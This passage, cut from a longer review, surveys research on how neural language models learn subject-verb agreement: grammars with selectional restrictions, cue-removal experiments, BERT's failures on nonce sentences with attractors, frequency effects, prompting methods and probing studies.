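With 17 nouns and 17 verbs, the one singular rule becomes 17 × 17 = 289 rules. Venant and Suzuki used 951 nouns and 54 verbs, and some of their symbols specify both a preposition and a noun, so that *talk* can favour *to the journalist* and *about the project*. Adding restrictions to their grammars raises the number of symbols for phrases and word classes from fewer than 30 to more than 17,000.

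There were too many probabilities to write by hand, so the researchers had CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, fill in missing subjects and objects, and used its predictions as probabilities. The five most likely subjects of *invest*, such as *bank* and *company*, account for about 75% of the total probability. On average, the main verb provides about two bits of information about its subject, equivalent to narrowing a set of equally likely nouns to a quarter of its size.

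They trained three types of model on between 3,000 and 400,000 sentences, with four runs for each size. The table gives the average F1 score over the 16 runs, calculated from each run's published result. F1 combines the share of a model's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Neither | Selectional restrictions only | Repeated nesting only | Both |
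|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound PCFG | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Neural PCFG | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Recurrent network grammar | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Venant and Suzuki conclude that repeated nesting is the stronger incentive by itself and that the combination is best. The averages for two of the models support the claim that the combination is best. The compound PCFG did better with nesting alone than with the combination, although ten of those 16 nesting-only runs had the same score, 0.59, and had probably settled on the same simple analysis. The neural PCFG gained almost nothing from either kind of evidence alone but a great deal from both together.

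The researchers suggest that the compound PCFG benefits less from selectional restrictions because it has only 90 symbols for representing them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the neural PCFG has the same number. The results also vary widely between runs, from 0.22 to 0.84 for the compound PCFG with both kinds of evidence, so four runs per condition are too few for firm comparisons between models.

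Venant and Suzuki also tested their models on sentences with randomly chosen nouns and verbs, and performance stayed about the same. Models trained with selectional restrictions evidently didn't need them to parse new sentences. So where the restrictions improved training, they helped the models learn the structure and didn't become a substitute for it, much like the word pairings at α = 1.4.

### Removing cues from real text

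Researchers can't set α in real text, but they can disrupt one kind of information and see what a model fails to learn. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) did this with function words such as *the*, *by* and *is*. They trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of Wikipedia and tested them on minimal pairs from BLiMP that had been altered in the same way.

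| Function words in the training text | Subject-verb agreement | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, 116 different words | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| Reduced to five | 58.9% | 70.9% |
| Expanded to about 1,200 | 65.6% | 69.7% |
| Chosen at random | 56.0% | 67.0% |
| Removed | 54.0% | 60.7% |

Yang and colleagues think a moderate amount of variety is best, as Hobbs and McCoy do for subjects. Across all tests, the loss from having only five function words was small and not quite statistically significant. The loss on agreement was larger, at ten points, but may have another cause. Reducing all auxiliary verbs to one form makes *is* and *are* identical, which removes some of the most common examples of agreement from the training text.

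For nouns and verbs, *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) compares the effects of removing co-occurrence information and removing word order. The researchers trained two types of transformer on about ten million words of speech to children. In one version of the text, they kept the main verb and replaced the other content words with random words of the same category, so that *you can eat your supper when it's cooked* became *you can eat your one when it's built*. In another, they shuffled the words of each sentence. They then tested how well the models could choose the right verb for an ordinary sentence.

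Both changes lowered accuracy, but shuffling lowered it more. This supports syntactic bootstrapping, the idea from research on children that learners use the structure around a verb to work out its meaning. The effect was stronger for mental verbs like *think* and *want* than for physical verbs like *push* and *eat*. In GPT-2, shuffling lowered accuracy by nine points for the mental verbs and five for the physical ones.

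To check whether shuffling simply destroys more information than replacing words does, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with nouns, keeping a noun and replacing the verbs, adjectives and adverbs around it. This time, replacement did more damage than shuffling. Nouns therefore depend more on which words occur with them, and verbs more on sentence structure. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two experiments replace different words, but it shows that shuffling isn't always more damaging.

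In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result for verbs in speech to children and extended the method to adult conversation and written text. Shuffling impaired the learning of verb meaning in all three, but less in speech than in writing. Sentence length may partly explain the difference. Written sentences averaged about 20 words, but sentences addressed to children averaged fewer than five, so shuffling can't move a verb far from its subject in them. The replacement method changed only about 10% of the words in speech to children but about a quarter in writing, which makes the effects of shuffling and replacement hard to compare across types of text.

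Padovani and colleagues also followed models trained on unaltered text as they learned. The models became good at choosing suitable verbs before they became reliable at agreement, and the gap was widest for speech to children. Collocational bootstrapping requires this order, since a learner has to know which words go together before it can use that knowledge to find the subject. But agreement may also come later simply because it is harder, or because the agreement tests used sentences built from templates while the verb test sentences came from the same source as the training text. A more direct test would measure agreement in the models trained with replaced words. If those models learned it more slowly, the missing pairings would be a likely cause.

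## Applying such tests to pretrained language models

Researchers who train their own networks know which words occur together in the training data, and how often, but outsiders rarely know this about a pretrained language model, which is trained on much of the web. That data may include the test sentences. The tokenizer may also split a single word into several pieces, and the model has learned some words far better than others. Some companies withhold their models' probabilities, so testers can only prompt the model for a judgement.

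### Preparing the sentences

BLiMP has been public since 2019, so any later model may have been trained on it. The easiest protection is to generate new sentences. Lepori and colleagues' grammar still works for this, but it can produce only a small number of different short sentences, and some are already online. A tester should therefore enlarge the vocabulary or favour longer sentences. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 BLiMP tests with a much larger vocabulary. They released the program as well as the sentences, so other testers can produce sets that no model has been trained on.

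Language models divide text into tokens, which are usually whole words for common words and pieces of words for rare ones. BERT fills a gap with a single token, so it can't choose between two verb forms unless each is one token. Goldberg therefore dropped the 23,368 of 152,300 pairs in Marvin and Linzen's test that contained *swims* or *admires*. He also dropped 680 Wikipedia sentences because of verb forms such as *contradicts* and *persists*. Dropping such items probably makes a test easier, because it removes mainly rare verbs, on which models make more agreement errors.

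Models that read from left to right don't need this restriction. The tester adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence,

log P(sentence) = Σ_t log P(token_t | earlier tokens),

and compares the totals for the two versions. The sum has to run past the verb. Suppose a model splits *admires* into *admire* and *s*. If the sum stops at the verb, *The pilot admire* can never be less probable than *The pilot admires*, because the longer string begins with the shorter one. The plural form would win every time. Including the rest of the sentence corrects this, because the model then has to continue with *the* directly after *admire*.

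Splitting also means that a model can recognise a plural that wasn't in its training data, because it receives *ferns*, for example, as *fern* and *s*. This doesn't show which noun is the subject, so it doesn't invalidate a test like Lepori and colleagues'. But it does weaken any claim that the model has learned a particular noun's number from context. Testers can avoid this problem by using irregular plurals like *men*, or invented words that they add to the model's vocabulary as single tokens.

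### Asking for a judgement

A tester who can't get a model's probabilities has to question the model directly. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. However, a model may give an absurd sentence such as *The fern hates the singers* a low rating because of its meaning. Asking the model to choose between *hates* and *hate* avoids this problem. Offering the two forms in both orders ensures that a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%.

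Asking a model whether a sentence is acceptable tests more than grammar, because the model also has to understand the task. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reports that GPT-4 is better than people at judging whether sentences follow standard grammar. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, appear unable to make explicit judgements, although the probabilities they assign to sentences contain the information. White and Arase found this gap in the small base model Gemma 4 E4B. On pairs with common words, it scored 78.3% when they compared sentence probabilities, but 56.4% when they asked whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". With very rare words, the question method gave 49.4%. A tester who used only that method might have concluded that the model knew almost no grammar.

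According to *Explain-then-Process* (2025), models that write out their reasoning typically begin by paraphrasing the sentence, and the paraphrase often hides the feature that makes the sentence ungrammatical. For example, a model that restates *The fern hate the singers* as "a plant dislikes some vocalists" has corrected the verb before judging the sentence. Asking for a single word, *hates* or *hate*, leaves less room for this error.

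The prompt can also include examples. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) showed each model ten sentences with the right answers, five grammatical and five not, before every test sentence. Such examples need to be chosen as carefully as a training set. If the subject is the first noun in all ten, they may lead the model to pick the first noun.

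Where available, probabilities are still the more direct measure, as long as the tester compares matched sentences. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports a large overlap in surprisal between different types of sentence, and concludes that probabilities are too blunt to measure syntactic knowledge directly. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) gives the usual defence of minimal pairs, which is that if both sentences mean the same, meaning should not make either more probable. A tester with access to a model's internal states can also train a probe to detect grammaticality. The probe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probabilities did, for single sentences as well as pairs.

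### BERT on meaningless sentences

In an early study, Goldberg tested two versions of BERT. The smaller one, BERT Base, chose the right verb in 96% to 97% of Wikipedia sentences, whether they had one attractor or four. On Gulordava and colleagues' English nonce sentences, it scored 83%, compared with 74% for their LSTM. Goldberg thought these results ruled out heavy reliance on selectional restrictions and suggested real syntactic generalisation.

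Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They took nine sentence structures from Marvin and Linzen's templates and generated 10,000 nonce sentences for each, half singular and half plural, so that guessing would score 50%. They gave any noun between the subject and verb the opposite number from the subject. They also tested BERT Base on Marvin and Linzen's sensible sentences and on Wikipedia sentences with the same structures.

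| Structure | Nonce example | Attractor | BERT on nonce sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | *The window fails* | none | little loss |
| Two verbs joined by *and* | *The pepper falls and pulls* | none | little loss |
| Verb inside a relative clause, with or without *that* (two structures) | *The rhyme that the elders **need** happens* | none | little loss |
| Verb in an embedded clause | *The prisons insist the surprise happens* | none | clear loss |
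| Across a prepositional phrase | *The gift in the origins reflects* | *origins* | near guessing |
| Across a relative clause about the subject | *The passion that identifies the sellers binds* | *sellers* | near guessing |
| Across a relative clause with its own subject, with or without *that* (two structures) | *The bombings that the tune picks flow* | *tune* | near guessing |

BERT did well on the sensible versions of all nine structures, so attractors alone didn't make it fail. Absurdity alone didn't either, except in sentences built like *The boy knows the girls play*. Ambiguity explains this exception, since a reader may at first take *the girls* to be what the boy knows. BERT did well on nonce sentences of this kind once the researchers added *that* or restricted the choice of the first verb.

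The scores near 50% also show that BERT did not always follow the nearest noun before the verb, since a model that did would have scored 0% on the sentences with attractors. BERT evidently used some mixture of cues that favoured the subject about as often as the attractor.

Lasri and colleagues replaced one word at a time in the Wikipedia sentences to find out which words mattered. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject had little effect, and so did replacing the attractor in some structures. Replacing the verb or a word close to it could hurt performance much more, even if that word was in a relative clause and irrelevant to agreement. BERT seems to have depended more on familiar sequences of words around the verb. This differs somewhat from the co-occurrence heuristic, because a model that relied on the fit between subject and verb should have done worse when the subject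 changed. BERT also often did better on the Wikipedia sentences, which come from its training text, than on Marvin and Linzen's. The researchers suspect that it had memorised some sequences, although the two sets may differ in other ways.

The disagreement with Goldberg comes largely from the test sentences. Of the 383 nonce pairs he scored, 311 had no attractor, and Lasri and colleagues also found little loss on most sentences of that kind. The other 72 pairs had one or two attractors. Gulordava and colleagues made nine nonce versions of each of 41 source sentences, so those 72 pairs probably come from seven or eight source sentences. The full set would contain only 369 nonce versions, so Goldberg's 383 pairs apparently include some of the original sentences.

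Still, BERT Base scored 81% on the 63 pairs with one attractor, too high to be guessing. Gulordava and colleagues' procedure leaves function words in place, and a word like *their* can reveal the subject's number to a model that processes the whole sentence. The sentences from Lasri and colleagues' templates are short and contain almost no such clues.

### How people do on the same structures

A model's trouble with meaningless sentences would be a clearer defect if people handled them as easily as sensible ones. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, using the same nine structures. Their 270 participants saw pairs like *The admissions sing* and *The admissions sings*, and chose the more correct sentence. Each structure had 30 sensible and 30 meaningless items, and about 20 people judged each item.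 To keep the test fair, the researchers excluded rare words and words that can be either nouns or verbs.

People did worse on the meaningless sentences in every structure except the simplest. The largest drops in accuracy tended to occur with attractors, where BERT's accuracy fell even more than people's. Across structures, people's accuracy on meaningless sentences explained 65% of the variation in BERT's, but people's scores varied much less. People also had trouble choosing the verb inside a relative clause, as in *The rhyme that the elders need happens*, where the words next to the verb are enough to choose correctly.

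The researchers conclude that people rely on meaning for agreement too, although linguists commonly assume that the agreement rule doesn't depend on meaning. The results also fit the weaker claim that people may know a rule that ignores meaning but make more mistakes when a sentence is hard to understand.

On either interpretation, requiring a model to lose no accuracy when the sentences stop making sense is too strict. A fairer standard is that it should lose no more than people do on the same items. BERT lost more than people did on sentences with attractors, but how much more is uncertain, because there were only 30 items of each kind and people compared two complete sentences while BERT filled a gap.

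### Rare words and unlikely verbs

Random replacement can also put unusual verbs into a sentence, and models handle some verbs worse than others even in sensible text. For *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia so that they could count what was in its training data. On nonce sentences, its error rate was 15.6% when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6% when they never had. A model that had only memorized pairs would have been wrong half the time on the unseen ones.

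These error rates are far lower than Lasri and colleagues' near-chance scores would suggest. One likely reason is that Wei and colleagues replaced only the subject and verb in real sentences, so most words around the verb stayed familiar.

The verb's frequency mattered much more than the pairing. *Combat*, which is also a common noun, occurs 102 times as often as *combats* in the training text. BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the right form of a verb was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the right one.

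To test whether frequency was the cause, the researchers removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back controlled numbers of them, and trained new models. A model that had seen a verb form only a few times often hadn't learned whether it was singular or plural. Learning this took between 10 and 100 examples. When one form of a verb was more common than the other, BERT tended to predict the common form even though a probe could still read the correct grammatical number from the verb's vector. Testers can reduce this effect by choosing verbs whose two forms are about equally common.

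In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) measured how much a model's score depends on the verbs used in the test. They put roughly a thousand verbs into templates that normally use only a few. On BLiMP's agreement templates, one version of BERT scored 90% with the original verbs and 73% with the longer list.

They also calculated how often the model would be correct if it picked its own verb, by dividing the total probability of all the correct forms by the total probability of all the forms, and got 81%. This figure is a better guide to the text a model would write, though the 73% better measures whether it can apply the rule to any verb. For instance, in *The senators that the skater [hidden verb] are young*, BERT gave *like* a higher probability than the correct *likes*, but its most probable verbs were *meets*, *encounters* and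 *sees*, which are all correctly singular.

In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) sorted agreement pairs from existing tests by the average frequency of all their content words in the training text. They tested the 2019 model GPT-2 XL and a small GPT-2 trained on 50 million words of what they describe as child-directed speech.

They also gave the models a form of memory. A program stored the context of every token in a collection of training text. For each prediction, it looked up the 16 stored contexts most similar to the current one and gave the words that had followed them a quarter of the weight. The table shows accuracy on subject-verb agreement.

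| Model | Common words | Middle | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 91% | 82% | 60% |
| Small GPT-2 with memory | 90% | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL with memory | 95% | 89% | 83% |

The memory helped with rare words but did almost nothing for common ones. It worked best when the stored passages had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence, while passages similar only in meaning mostly didn't help. A gap of at least 12 points remained in both models.

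White and Arase found agreement far more stable in newer models. The rarest words in their tests occur between about 16 and 160 times per billion words of English, and the common ones between about 3 and 300 times per million. Averaged over all 67 tests, seven base models with up to 72 billion parameters scored only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower on the rarest words than on the common ones. The losses were largest on tests that require knowledge of a particular word, for example that someone can be *lauded* but not *toiled*, while agreement stayed stable or sometimes improved. Greater size did not prevent these losses, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

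The age of the models is one likely reason for the contrast with Liu and Kim's results, but the studies' designs differ too. White and Arase filled the same templates with words from each frequency range, whereas Liu and Kim sorted existing pairs, so their pairs with rare words may also have been harder in other ways. Seeing word endings may have helped the newer models too, since tokenizers are more likely to split rare words into pieces.

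### Nouns known only from pictures

A model can learn from text alone that *dogs* is plural, because the word often appears near *are* and *these*. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested nouns whose number a model could not learn this way. They added two new tokens, written here as *wug* and *wugs*, to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both images and text. The model received each token as a single unit, so it could not use the final *s* to identify the plural. Both tokens started with vectors close to the average of 28 singular nouns and their plurals, with random variation.

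In one version of the experiment, the model received pictures of an invented creature, either alone or with another of its kind. The captions were identical except for the new token, as in *Look at the wug* and *Look at the wugs*. Training adjusted only the vectors of the two new tokens. The other version had no pictures and indicated number in the sentences, for example with *one* or *several*.

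The researchers then tested agreement in sentences with an adjective and a noun as the subject, up to three prepositional phrases that each contained an attractor, and a verb. They used 700 pairs for each number of attractors and trained the new vectors 50 times for each version. Accuracy fell as attractors were added and was lower than for real nouns, but it stayed above chance with any number of attractors, whether the nouns came from pictures or from text. With pictures, the smaller model averaged 74.4%, compared with 67.4% with a different creature and 69.5% with pink blobs.

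The model can't have learned from co-occurrence in text which new noun was plural. Neither token had occurred in any text before the experiment, and during training both occurred in the same captions, so only the pictures distinguished them. Because the rest of the network was frozen, the model also couldn't have learned a new way of handling agreement for these words, so it must have handled agreement the way it already did for real nouns.

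During training, the vector for *wug* moved towards those of singular nouns, and the vector for *wugs* towards those of plural nouns. A plausible reason is that a picture of one creature already leads the network to predict a singular noun in the caption, so making the new vector more like a singular noun's can reduce the network's errors. Before adding the words, the researchers had found ways to change the verb's number by altering the network's internal states. These worked about equally well for nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text.

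The model learned the number of real nouns mainly from text, and had presumably learned from captioned images to connect those nouns with pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that it formed the category of plural nouns without co-occurrence. The result therefore fits Hobbs and McCoy's idea that word pairings can lead to a rule that no longer depends on them. It is better evidence about how the model handles number than about whether it can find the subject, because the subject was the first noun in every test sentence.

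### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

If grammatical number is a general category inside a model, the same parts of the network might be active for *these dogs* and *dogs bark*. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues looked for such parts in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025). For each BLiMP test, they compared how strongly each unit responded at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and selected the 1% of units with the clearest difference. When they did this separately on two halves of the same test, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same.

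Researchers compared the units selected for tests of three kinds of agreement: between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a word like *herself* and the noun it refers to. Tests of different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their selected units on average. Agreement tests shared only 6% to 8% with tests of other grammatical rules, and two random selections would share 1%. Switching off the units selected for a test lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from less than one point in one model to 21 in another.

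These models seem to have some general mechanism for agreement, not just a separate one for each construction. But the result is weak evidence about how they find the subject. A model that always made the verb agree with the most plausible noun would also have to represent singular and plural, and it could use the same units to do so.

Some of the units may respond to errors in general. When the researchers swapped nouns or verbs to damage only the meaning of a sentence, the units that responded had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, close to the 15% overlap between some kinds of agreement. The researchers also switched off the units for only one test at a time, so how much the shared units contribute is unclear.

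*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how a Pythia model encodes subject-verb agreement, and reports that its findings hold for larger Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

### Larger and newer models

BERT, which scored near chance, is a small model from 2018, and later results give no reason to expect the same from large current models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a large model outperformed people on almost all the nested agreement structures tested. Some of these structures have a prepositional phrase between an embedded subject and its verb, a three-word addition that had caused accuracy to fall sharply. The paper cites the view that large models do well because they have perfect access to a lot of context.

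Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used template-generated sentences to test models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1. Some of their grammars followed the structure of real languages, while others used counting rules, such as always making *doesn't* the fifth word (*a woman reads a doesn't chapter*). In English and Italian, the models were better at judging sentences from the natural grammars, and the difference was greater for larger models. The units that mattered most for these grammars were also active when the researchers replaced the vocabulary with invented words, so the models' sensitivity to structure doesn't depend on knowing the words. However, the ungrammatical sentences had their last two words swapped, as in *a woman reads chapter a*, and a model can detect this without finding the subject.

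Attractors still affect some newer models, though usually without reversing their preference for the correct verb. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports average surprisal of 5.5 bits for grammatical verbs and 11.3 bits for ungrammatical ones in a group of transformers, including several with fewer than a billion parameters. That difference corresponds to a factor of about 56 in probability. After a singular subject, a plural attractor made the wrong verb 2.4 bits less surprising, which weakens the preference for the correct verb but would not reverse a typical one.

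*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models make agreement errors in some structures that are also hard for people, and suggests that the models may be using specific patterns instead of one general rule. Such errors alone can't show whether a model has the general rule, because people who know the rule make them too.

None of these studies tests the largest models on meaningless sentences with attractors, the combination that BERT failed on. The closest test of a current model is Studdiford and Misra's, which used two small versions of Qwen3-VL. They drew nouns, adjectives and verbs from lists, apparently without matching their meanings. Even with three attractors, both versions scored above chance on newly learned nouns and did better on familiar ones.
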